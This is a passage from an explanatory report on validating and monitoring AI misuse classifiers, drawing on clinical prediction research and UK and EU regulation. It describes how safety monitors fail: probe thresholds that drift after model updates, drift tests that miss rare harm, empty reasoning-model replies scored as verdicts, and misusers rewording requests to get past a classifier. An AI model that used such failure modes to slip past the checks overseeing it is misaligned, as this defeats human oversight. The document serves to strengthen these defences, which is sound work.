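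Researchers published EuroSCORE II in 2012, some 13 years after the original EuroSCORE, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. The replacement has also mispredicted mortality. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* reports that it consistently predicted more deaths than occurred in 103,404 procedures. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports the opposite error at one Latin American heart centre, where predicted mortality was 3.1% and observed mortality was 7.9%, so no single adjustment to the model would have suited both groups.

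An older model can also make worse decisions at a fixed threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. At a threshold of 10%, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients than it had in the earlier period.

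But drift does not always affect decisions. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals until 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the AUROC and the net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not change significantly, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Each model had been trained on its own hospital's data, and the researchers followed them for only three or four years. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company.

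### Activation probes after an update of the model they read

An activation probe reads the hidden states of a language model, so its inputs change when the developer updates that model, even if users type the same words as before. Hospital models have no equivalent source of shift. A guard model that reads only users' messages is unaffected by the update, but one that reads replies has a milder shift because the updated model may write differently.

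Shire and Kim tested what happens when a developer updates the model without changing the probe. They trained linear probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They ran the same test prompts through the updated model, using the old probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases. They counted a case as a failure if the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved.

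By that standard, the false-positive rate was too high in ten cases and too low in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a probe built on the basic version of Mistral-7B, an open model, was used on the version trained to follow instructions. In the running example, that increase would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,100 a day to about 151,200. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 2,520 hours a day instead of 168.

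The AUROC for the same probe fell by only 0.0058, and it changed no more than that in any of the 18 cases. An update that raises every prompt's score by the same amount does not change their order or the AUROC, but it pushes many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. The probe caught 79% of harmful prompts after the update, up from 40%, because it was flagging far more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless.

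Only one failure went in the other direction, and it would be easier to overlook. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and its sensitivity fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. If the false-positive rate had started at 1%, the service's false alarms would drop from about 10,000 a day to 550. A manager might welcome the shorter queue without realising that the probe now caught half as much harm.

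#### How often a live service should expect this

The study's 11 failures in 18 cases probably overstate the risk for a service that already runs a chat model. Nine of the cases, eight of the nine in the first group and one in the second, involve adapting a basic text-prediction model to follow instructions. The other case in the first group compares two basic models.

In the other eight of the 18 cases, one instruction-following version replaced another, as would happen on a live service. Only two of those failed: the Mistral update that halved sensitivity and an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 that slightly more than doubled the false-positive rate.

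The comparison is imperfect because Shire and Kim gave every model in the first group raw text, but used each model's own chat format in the second group, except for the one basic model. They also report that another team, working at the same time, found that updating an already trained chat model moved thresholds less than updating a basic model.

Strict thresholds failed more often. Eleven cases failed when Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and six failed when they set it to flag 5%. Classifier B's threshold is far stricter than either, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the scores of harmless prompts followed a bell curve, an update that raised them all by enough to increase a 1% false-positive rate to 15% would increase B's rate from 0.05% to 2.3%, and its false alarms from 500 a day to about 23,000. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, so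 this calculation is a guide only to the direction of the change.

The overall false-positive rate can also stay fairly stable while false positives rise sharply for particular users. After an update of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on ordinary harmless prompts, but it more than doubled on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded to sound dangerous.

#### Finding and repairing the failure

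The check that Shire and Kim propose needs no new labels. The team keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and compares the mean and spread of their scores before and after. Suppose the old scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold was 2.33, so 1% of prompts scored above it. If the new mean is 0.8 and the new standard deviation is 1.2, the threshold is only 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and about 10% of prompts score above it. The check raises an alarm if the estimated share of harmless prompts above the threshold has at least doubled or halved.

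Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of case and layer from the first group, where a layer is a stage of processing inside the language model.

| Check | Failures caught | Unaffected probes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
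| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting how many stored prompts cross the threshold works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. The general test catches slightly more failures, but it also flags almost half of the probes that are fine.

To repair the probe, the team moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of the same prompts on the updated model. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate on separate prompts to within 2% of its target. It did not always restore sensitivity. For the Mistral probe with the largest rise, sensitivity was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

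The stored prompts must still resemble the service's harmless traffic. Nobody outside the team should be able to alter them, because even a little contamination can ruin the new threshold. Using recent unlabelled traffic instead is also risky. One such method keeps the flagged share of traffic roughly constant, so it raised the threshold when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic in Shire and Kim's tests, and sensitivity fell to between 21% and 32%.

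Shire and Kim tested only open models with at most nine billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they make no claim about any deployed system. They chose their definition of failure after seeing the first results, although the rise to 15% would count as failure under any sensible definition. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which fine-tuning often damaged the AUROC of frozen probes, and cannot explain why their results differ. A good AUROC after an update is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for relying on a classifier.

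### What simulated drift can and cannot show

A simulation by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, suggested that performance can fall more drastically. They trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and artificially distorted the embeddings instead of updating the language model. A small distortion cut the AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%, so a team that watched only average confidence could miss the drop in AUROC.

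The noise level of 0.02 used by Sahoo and colleagues turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees, much more than the one degree or so they state. Their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, which produces a noise vector about 0.6 times as long as the embedding.

Random noise is also a poor model of an update. Training tends to move similar texts in similar ways, whereas independent noise scrambles the differences between them that a classifier relies on. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of drift in production as an unknown. In the real updates that Shire and Kim studied, the ranking of prompts barely changed, but the threshold failed. The simulation shows that a classifier can be wrong with high confidence when its inputs change enough, but not how often an update changes them that much.

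### How using a classifier changes its data

Using a model changes the data that later models learn from, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a hospital model correctly flags a patient as likely to die, and doctors save the patient. The hospital's records now include a patient who had every sign of danger and survived. A model retrained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous those signs are.

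Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- Hospitals used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once. It lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, adds that this was with sensitivity held at 90%.
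- Hospitals used a model that predicts kidney injury, then built a new one that predicts death. The new model lost between 8% and 15% of its specificity.
- Hospitals used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by between 1% and 28%.

Retraining, the obvious remedy for an outdated model, caused the damage in the first scenario. The losses are simulated, and their size depends on how often doctors act on a warning and how well the treatment works. In a statement quoted in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the researchers argue that the findings apply equally to predictive models outside health care.

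When a platform acts on a safety classifier's output, it can distort the labels used to retrain the classifier if those labels are based on consequences. For example, if the platform removes threats within seconds, hardly anyone sees or reports them, so a classifier retrained on user reports would learn that such posts are harmless. A team can avoid this by recording every intervention and excluding the affected items wherever labels depend on what happened next. Labels from reviewers who read the item itself don't have this problem, but reviewers who see the classifier's score first can also distort the labels if they come to trust it more than their own reading.

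People also change their behaviour once a classifier starts to block them. Some harmless users learn to avoid the words that trigger it, or stop using the service. The measured false-positive rate then falls, although the classifier is no better and those users are worse off.

Adaptation by people who misuse the service can be just as misleading. Suppose classifier B blocks 90 harmful exchanges a day and misses ten. A month later, of the 90 people it used to block, 30 have given up, 30 are still blocked, and 30 have found wording that B misses. B now catches 30 of 70 harmful exchanges, a sensitivity of 43%. Confirmed misuse in the service's records has fallen by two-thirds, but the number of harmful exchanges that get through has risen from ten to 40 a day.

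## Monitoring, recalibration and repeat testing

In that last example, B's flags would fall only from 590 a day to 530, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. Reviewers would notice that under 6% of the flags were now correct, compared with 15% before, but the same would happen if two-thirds of the people misusing the service had simply left. Only evidence about the exchanges B did not flag can distinguish between the two explanations. A monitoring plan therefore needs quick, easily collected signals that something has changed, and a slower supply of labels to find out what has changed.

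### What to log

For every exchange, the system should record the time, the unrounded score, the action, the language, the product, and the versions of the classifier, threshold, policy and underlying AI model. It should also record whether the classifier returned a usable score. These records need not include the text of the conversations, so the team can keep them for longer than the conversations themselves. Without version numbers, the team cannot match a jump in flags to a model update made the day before.

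### Signals that need no labels

The simplest signal is the daily number of flags. If flags arrived independently, B's count would usually stay within about 50 of 590, and a day with 700 would be a clear warning. Real counts vary more because of weekends and news events, so the team should set its limits from past counts for the same weekday. It should also count flags separately for each language and product, because a language with 2% of the traffic might produce 12 flags a day, and losing all of them would hardly change the total.

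A second signal is how often only one of two detectors, such as a guard model and an activation probe, flags an exchange. A rise suggests that one detector has changed or encountered something new, but does not show which one. The rate does not rise if both detectors miss the same new kind of harm.

The third signal is the distribution of scores, which can shift before many exchanges cross the threshold. A common way to watch it is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares recent scores with a fixed reference set. For every possible score x, the test takes the share of scores at or below x in each set. Its result, D, is the largest difference between the two shares:

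D = max over x of |share of recent scores ≤ x − share of reference scores ≤ x|

Suppose 90 of 100 reference scores are at or below 0.1, but only 60 of the latest 100 are. The two proportions differ by 0.30, and if no other score gives a larger difference, D is 0.30. In a sliding window, each new score replaces the oldest one, and the monitor recalculates D.

Such frequent testing produces false alarms. In a single comparison of two sets of 100 scores, D exceeds about 0.19 by chance one time in 20, so a monitor that makes hundreds of comparisons needs a higher limit. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the highest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values, which was 0.292 in one configuration.

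### How well the window test works

Leong tested this monitor on two small classifiers and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish or public jailbreak prompts. The monitor detected the change in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100 scores, detection took 39.7 items on average. The other 106 runs failed because the monitor raised a false alarm, either before the change or on a matching stream with no change, and not because it missed a change.

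The delay ranged from about 24 items for one small classifier on jailbreak prompts to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish, so a delay measured on one classifier does not reliably predict the delay for another.

False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. Each stream had only 500 items, and the example service handles 2,000 times as many in a day. If it monitored every exchange with the same settings, it might get about 40 to 190 false alarms a day. Comparing one large random sample an hour would work better. Larger samples also reveal smaller changes. With 10,000 scores in each set, the limit for a single comparison falls from 0.19 to 0.019.

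These rates also came from one source of harmless prompts. When Leong mixed in assistant chats, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate for one of the small classifiers rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main problem. The classifier scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before measuring, so the full mixture might have produced more false alarms.

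An alarm means that the scores have changed, not that the classifier has become less accurate. In Leong's streams, harmless prompts gave way to mostly harmful ones, so even a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm, as in the earlier example of a revised policy, where none of the scores changed.

The KS test also barely responds to rare harm. In a simulation with a window of 100, the new kind of prompt had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the monitor detected it 80% of the time. Harmful exchanges are 0.01% of the example service's traffic, and a tenfold increase would change D by less than 0.001. The same increase would add about 810 flags a day, which would be immediately visible in the flag count. The KS test is better suited to changes that affect most users' scores, such as an update of the underlying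 model or a software bug.

For small changes that persist, statisticians often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

Here z is how far the latest score lies above the reference average, in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance. One slightly high score makes little difference, but hundreds of them build up to an alarm. In Leong's simulation, CUSUM detected a new kind of prompt after about 930 items when it made up 4% of traffic, which is still 400 times the prevalence of harm in the example. CUSUM may not work on real traffic. Its false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run on mixed prompts and was 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

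### Empty answers that count as scores

Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards any limit on output length. Leong asked three 2025 reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, the models returned no scores because the reasoning used all the tokens. With a limit of 500, they returned 299 of 300 scores.

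In an earlier test, Leong's software had read empty replies as 1.0, so several models appeared to classify every prompt as harmful. If the software had read empty replies as 0, it would have let every prompt through.

A slightly higher token limit could cause a failure that is harder to notice. To return scores for half of the prompts in each group, o3 needed 46 tokens for simple, harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with attack text attached. At 80 tokens, it returned a score for only 13% of the harmful prompts, while the curve Leong fitted to the harmless prompts implies that it would score almost all of them. On a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the log would show valid scores for more than 99% of traffic. The software should treat an empty reply as a failure, and the team should regularly send known harmful items through the live system.

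### A steady supply of labels

If flags go to reviewers, their decisions give the team labels without extra work, but if the classifier blocks automatically, someone has to read and label a sample of the blocked exchanges. Labelling two hundred flagged exchanges a week is enough to measure a positive predictive value of 15% to within five percentage points.

The team needs several sources of evidence about misses. Each week it can rerun a stored set of harmful items, whose labels stay valid until the policy changes. Because the items stay the same, a drop in sensitivity suggests a change in the system rather than an unlucky sample. A stored set cannot reveal new kinds of misuse, so the team also needs fresh harmful items from experts, user reports and enforcement cases. With 100 a month, it can measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six points. It can also keep labelling a weighted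 sample of unflagged traffic, as in the silent trial, and combine several months of results if the classifier has not changed. Together these checks come close to the recurring local validation that some researchers recommend for hospitals.

### When nobody may read the inputs

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose a workaround for customers whose contracts forbid the provider's staff from reading their traffic. A separate model receives each input and the guard's decision, and estimates whether the decision was correct. It is trained on labelled public data, so nobody has to read the customer's data.

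The Microsoft researchers tested this on 13 public datasets, holding out each in turn. They used three guards: Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Granite Guardian's decisions were right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, shown ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether those decisions were right 84% of the time. For the two stronger guards, the best results were 11 and 14 points better than assuming every decision was right.

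The method cannot estimate a guard's overall accuracy. GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues took probabilities from smaller models. Even the best of these had an average calibration error of about 20 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets. Classifier B makes about 510 mistakes in a million exchanges, but an evaluator that wrongly doubted 1% of the classifier's correct decisions would raise about 10,000 false doubts in the same million exchanges.

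The probabilities are more useful for ranking. The three guards were wrong in 33% to 44% of their decisions. By keeping only the decisions that the evaluator rated most likely to be correct, the researchers could hold the error rate to 10% while keeping 24% to 36% of them. A service could send the rest to a stronger automated check. However, the evaluator has to read the inputs, which some contracts also forbid. When the researchers gave it only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each input, they could keep 14% of one guard's decisions at the same error rate, and under 2% of the other two guards'.

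### Who responds to an alarm

Jenkins and colleagues list several steps between collecting new data and updating a model, including assigning responsibility and recording what was done. A monitoring plan should name a person and a deadline for each kind of alarm. An engineer might have an hour to look for technical causes, such as a model update or a rise in empty replies. If the engineer finds none, a reviewer could label 100 recent flags the same day to see whether misuse or false alarms had increased. A named manager would then decide what to change.

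The manager also needs a safe fallback. Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts because doctors and nurses kept watching the patients. A service that relies on its classifier as the main safeguard may have no other protection when the classifier is turned off, so it should keep an earlier version ready to run or be able to restrict its riskiest features. Going back to an earlier activation probe also means going back to the AI model it was built for.

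### Repairs, from the smallest up

Clinical researchers usually try small repairs before large ones. Two of the repairs adjust a model's probabilities with the formula

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where a is the intercept and b is the slope.

| Repair | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Recent harmless items to restore the false-positive rate, and harmful ones to check sensitivity | Sensitivity may fall, and the probabilities stay wrong |
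| Adjust the intercept (change a, keep b at 1) | Enough labels to compare observed with predicted harm | Changes the odds of every item equally, even if only one kind of harm has become more common |
| Adjust the slope too (change a and b) | Harmful and harmless items across the range of scores | With few harmful items, a handful of wrong labels can distort every score |
| Refit the model with the same inputs and design | A new training set and separate test data | May learn quirks of the new data and forget older harms |
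| Rebuild with new inputs, design or labels | Everything the original development needed | Can introduce new faults, and earlier test results no longer apply |

If reviewers find half as many harmful exchanges as the scores predict, and the probabilities are small, the intercept adjustment roughly halves the odds. A score of 10% becomes 5.3%. A threshold of 1% on the new scores is equivalent to one of about 2% on the old scores, so for a single action the team could move the threshold instead. The adjustment matters more when several actions depend on the same probability. The prevalence correction described earlier is also an intercept adjustment, but with a calculated from the change in prevalence.

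The first three repairs leave the scores in the same order as long as b is positive, so a classifier that ranks items badly needs refitting or rebuilding.

Jenkins and colleagues mention a "closed test procedure" for choosing between repairs, which compares a fully revised model with each simpler option and keeps the simplest one that does not fit the new data significantly worse. The procedure was designed for regression models with few coefficients, but a team with a large guard model could apply the same principle by comparing the options on held-out data.

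Refitting is not always worth the risk. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on 2010 and 2011 data to predict kidney injury at a Kansas medical centre. Refitting them on data from later years improved the AUROC by at most 0.051. Combining an adapted old model with a refitted one worked better than refitting alone. A safety team has an even stronger reason to keep its old data, because a rare kind of harm may not appear in the last few months of data.

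Some clinical researchers propose models that update themselves with each new patient. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that each version can be tested only on the next patient, so they suggest validating the updating system instead of every version. This approach would be risky for a safety classifier, because some of the data it learned from would come from people who misuse the service. Jenkins and colleagues also propose continuous monitoring with occasional updates, which leaves time to test each version.

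### Which changes require repeat testing

After a change, the classifier should return to the earliest stage whose evidence no longer applies. It should then repeat the later stages, except those whose old results still hold.

| Change | Where to restart | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold, same action | Silent trial | Rescore stored external test data that played no part in choosing the threshold, then count flags on live traffic |
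| New policy | Written requirements, then first gate | Relabel the test data and retrain if the classifier fails |
| New language | Second gate | Test on independently written and labelled items in that language, then run a silent trial on its users |
| New underlying model, activation probe | First gate | Recompute the hidden states and reset the threshold |
| New underlying model, guard that reads replies | Second gate | Test on replies written by the new model |
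| New underlying model, guard that reads only prompts | Third gate | Estimate the risk again, because each miss may do more harm |
| Retraining | First gate | Use fresh test data and repeat the adversarial testing |

If the action changes along with the threshold, the team is using the classifier for a new purpose and should start again from the written requirements. A new policy requires testing even for a classifier whose prompt includes the policy, because any edit to the prompt creates a new classifier. The frozen-probe study showed that a good AUROC after a model update is not enough to approve a probe for continued use.

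The impact study is the slowest test to repeat. If the action, the reviewers' instructions and the operating point stay the same, its results may carry over to a retrained classifier. The results become less relevant as misuse changes or the underlying model becomes more capable.

### Change plans approved in advance

Medical device makers also want to update their models often, and US law lets them have some changes approved in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

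A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends limiting their number. The second is a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks. In its 2024 issue of the same guidance, the FDA covers both manual and automatic updates and says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. The guidance is not binding, but the exemption from new applications is written into law.

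RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how other countries can adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The rules for newer kinds of AI are less settled. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

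A plan for classifier B might allow monthly retraining on newly labelled exchanges, with no change to the policy, languages or action. Each new version would have to keep its false-positive rate at or below 0.05%, come within three percentage points of the old version's sensitivity on the same harmful items, and have a positive net benefit in a week-long silent trial. If it failed any of these tests, the old version would stay in place.

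The "old version" here should be the last one that went through every gate, not last month's. If each of ten updates lowered B's sensitivity by just under three percentage points, all ten would pass when compared with their predecessors, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to little more than 60%. Similarly, under US law, a maker that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the existing device as it was before any changes made under that device's plan.

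A change plan cannot cover every change a safety team may need to make. Retraining on more examples of a known fraud is easy to plan for, but when people find a new way past the classifier, the team may need a repair within hours, before it can finish the tests in the plan. The plan can still set rules for emergencies, such as allowing a temporary, stricter threshold while the team tests a permanent repair. It should also set an expiry date for that threshold, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless users while it is in force.

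## Who sets the pass marks and who checks them

In the stages described, the team that builds or buys a classifier sets its own pass marks and does much of the checking. A company in a hurry to launch has a reason to be lenient with itself. The closest thing to an official pass mark for harmful-content classifiers is in the United Kingdom, where the law now requires some detection technology to meet a minimum standard before a regulator can order anyone to use it.

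The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a social media or search company to look for terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content with technology that Ofcom or a body it appoints has accredited. For CSEA content, the order can cover private messages as well as public posts, so an inaccurate classifier could scan the private messages of millions of people. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (May 2026) set out the accuracy standards that Ofcom advised the government to adopt.

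### An audit of the developer's evidence

Ofcom recommended an audit, in which assessors grade evidence that the developer submits. The evidence has to cover 16 objectives, grouped under four principles.

| Principle | Weight | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 30% | Thorough evaluation on suitable data, consistent results, and a comparison with expert human judgement |
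| Fairness | 30% | Efforts to find and reduce bias, careful data processing, and decisions that people can understand |
| Robustness | 30% | Secure development, stable performance, recovery from failures, and resistance to attack |
| Maintainability | 10% | Plans for updates, monitoring, data storage and customer feedback |

Each objective has a set of questions. An answer earns five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The assessors convert the points into scores out of 100. To pass, a product needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle and 60 overall.

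If an objective had five questions, four full answers and one blank would earn 80, two full answers would earn 40, and five answers with notable limitations would earn only 20. If all four scores are at least 60, their weighted average must be too, so the overall mark can never change the result.

The 80 is a grade for evidence and does not mean 80% accuracy. The standards set no maximum false-positive rate and no minimum sensitivity. They require the developer to report the false-positive rate but leave the choice of other measures open. The developers of classifiers A and B in the running example could both document their results thoroughly, even though 99% of A's flags would be wrong. The results must support the claim that the product suits its intended setting, so an assessor could still decide that A raises too many false alarms and mark it down.

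There is a case for leaving the number out, because the right limit depends on prevalence and on what happens when content is flagged, and Ofcom doesn't know either until it considers a particular service. Ofcom also wanted one set of standards for both kinds of content, although recognising terrorism content often requires more judgement about context. The drawback is that developers largely choose their own pass marks, and an assessor then decides whether the choice was reasonable.

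Compared with the clinical stages, the audit covers internal validation well and external validation only in part. Developers have to show that their data can test how the product handles unfamiliar material, but nobody else has to run the product. The audit doesn't check whether using the product reduces harm, though it covers attacks and maintenance, which the three clinical stages leave out.

Developers who had no access to the relevant data can ask Ofcom to leave up to three objectives out of the calculation. These can include the comparison with expert human judgement, so in principle a product could be accredited without it.

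### The argument over independent testing

Ofcom also considered independent performance testing, in which it or another body would run all products of the same type on the same dataset. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom decided against making this testing mandatory.

The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious crime in the UK, told Ofcom that testing every product on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could help build trust in the results. Videntifier, which sells software that matches images against databases of known illegal material, suggested a standard test database. But the NCA also asked who could legally supply, check and store such a collection. Google pointed out that companies and countries define terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content differently,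 so a product might fail because it was built for another definition.

The NCA wanted test sets to have a stated ratio of illegal to harmless items. Ofcom did not favour a fixed ratio, but thought test data should ideally reflect that most real content is harmless. Testers can account for this by measuring sensitivity on one set of illegal items and the false-positive rate on a much larger set of harmless ones. They can then use the formula given earlier to calculate the positive predictive value for any prevalence, though it is harder to find harmless items that resemble a real service's traffic.

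Another reason Ofcom gave for not telling developers which dataset to use in their own tests was that it could not easily tell whether they had run the tests honestly or used extra processing to improve the results. That is true, but it applies at least as much to an audit of tests for which the developer also chose the data. If developers may not report their tests honestly, somebody else should run them.

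The case of the Epic Sepsis Model suggests that an audit might miss a lot. An assessor who did not ask how Epic had defined sepsis could have judged the company's own test results robust and comprehensive. The Michigan researchers found the fault because they did not have to rely on Epic's account.

The social media company X asked for products to be evaluated continuously on its own platform. Ofcom replied that when it accredits a product, it does not yet know which service might have to use it. Ofcom will consider independent compatibility testing before it orders a company to use a product. This is the right point to test the product on the service's own traffic, but Ofcom has promised only to consider it. Ofcom also puts off the human rights assessment that several campaign groups wanted at accreditation.

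Cyacomb, which makes detection software, asked which updates would take a product outside its accreditation. Ofcom says it will decide while setting up the scheme. Makers of medical devices can settle this question beforehand with change control plans. Without an answer in advance, a developer might delay a useful repair to avoid losing accreditation, or retrain a product so heavily that the evidence behind its accreditation no longer applies.

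### What is in force in Britain

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), the accuracy standards did not yet exist in law in February 2026, and Ofcom had issued no orders under this power. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom or its appointed body must still accredit a product before Ofcom can order a company to use it. Accreditation does not mean Ofcom endorses the product or that the product complies with other laws. For CSEA content, Ofcom can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop or find technology that meets the standards.

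Ofcom can also promote classifiers less forcefully, through its codes of practice. Ofcom explains that companies do not have to follow these codes but count as complying with their legal duties if they do. In June 2025, it proposed that certain relatively large platforms should look for "proactive technology", meaning automated detection of illegal or harmful content, and use it if it was accurate, effective and free enough from bias. The proposal covered child abuse material, fraud and some other illegal behaviour. A code cannot recommend using proactive technology to scan private communications.

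Ofcom called this a principles-based measure. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, observes that it described a process for evaluating and configuring the technology but set no concrete limits on its performance. He points out that a legal duty to detect and remove content affects freedom of expression, so human rights law requires the duty to be clear and certain. Two platforms could follow the same process and settle on very different false-positive rates, and users could not predict which posts either would remove.

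These criteria are only partly settled. On 16 November 2026, the government put before Parliament a new draft code recommending that relevant platforms use proactive technology to find previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, says that Parliament has 40 days to object and that the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the code, so they cannot apply before mid-January 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm.

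### Error rates under European law

The European Union relies more on publication than on approval. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language, so a platform whose classifier works in English but fails in Maltese cannot report only an average.

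The law does not define the rate of error, so a platform could report a low rate even if its classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose a platform uses classifier B to remove posts automatically, and 500 of the 590 posts it removes each day are removed wrongly. If 25 of the people affected appeal and win, the platform could report that it reversed 4% of automated removals, although 85% were mistakes. The figure would also leave out the ten harmful posts that B missed. A more useful rule would require each platform to label a random sample of removed posts and another of posts it left up, and to publish the sample sizes with the results.

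### What AI developers publish

AI companies have published a fair amount about their misuse classifiers, but mostly about how often the classifiers interrupt people. The published evidence on four of the systems discussed earlier covers different stages of testing.

| System | Main published evidence | Stage it belongs to | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | Share of live traffic that the system would refuse, and results of expert attacks | Silent trial, and the adversarial part of external validation | Share of ordinary misuse that gets through |
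| Google's Gemini probes | Errors on test sets that differ from the training data, and false alarms on stored user traffic | Internal validation and part of external validation | Results from a silent trial |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguards | Share of sessions that trigger a safeguard, and the size of later reductions | Monitoring | Sensitivity before and after each reduction |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's own tests, and comparisons that outsiders can run because the model is public | Internal validation and part of external validation | Error rates on the platforms that use it |

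None of this evidence compares the harm done with and without the classifier, so it does not reach the third clinical stage.

Anthropic said that, in its own tests, a retrained classifier cut Fable 5's biology hand-overs by about 85%, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier still catches. If classifier A's flags fell by 85%, from 10,089 a day to about 1,500, it might still catch all 90 of the harmful exchanges it used to catch, or it might miss every one. Users would welcome the change equally in either case. Publishing the classifier's sensitivity on a fixed set of harmful requests, before and after the update, would show which had happened.

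Comparing one release with the next can also mislead, as OpenAI acknowledges for GPT-6 Astra's safety scores. A company could solve this by running the old and new systems on the same new test set and publishing both results.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because a precise list of what a classifier misses would help people misuse the service. But publishing the classifier's overall sensitivity, the number of items used to measure it and who labelled them would give those people little help. For riskier details, an outside assessor can read the full evidence and publish a conclusion, much as the AI Security Institute recommends.

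### Grading a classifier by its evidence

GRASP, a framework that Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego published in 2019, gives each clinical prediction tool a grade for the most advanced stage at which it has good evidence.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C3 | Internal validation |
| C2 | External validation, once |
| C1 | External validation, more than once |
| B | Studies of usability or likely effect, before routine use |
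| A3 | Impact after introduction, based on users' opinions |
| A2 | Impact after introduction, from observational studies |
| A1 | Impact after introduction, from experiments |

Constitutional Classifiers++, the best documented of these systems, earns a C3 for Anthropic's own tests. A strict grader would not go higher, because the silent trial had no reference labels and the expert attacks did not measure ordinary misuse.

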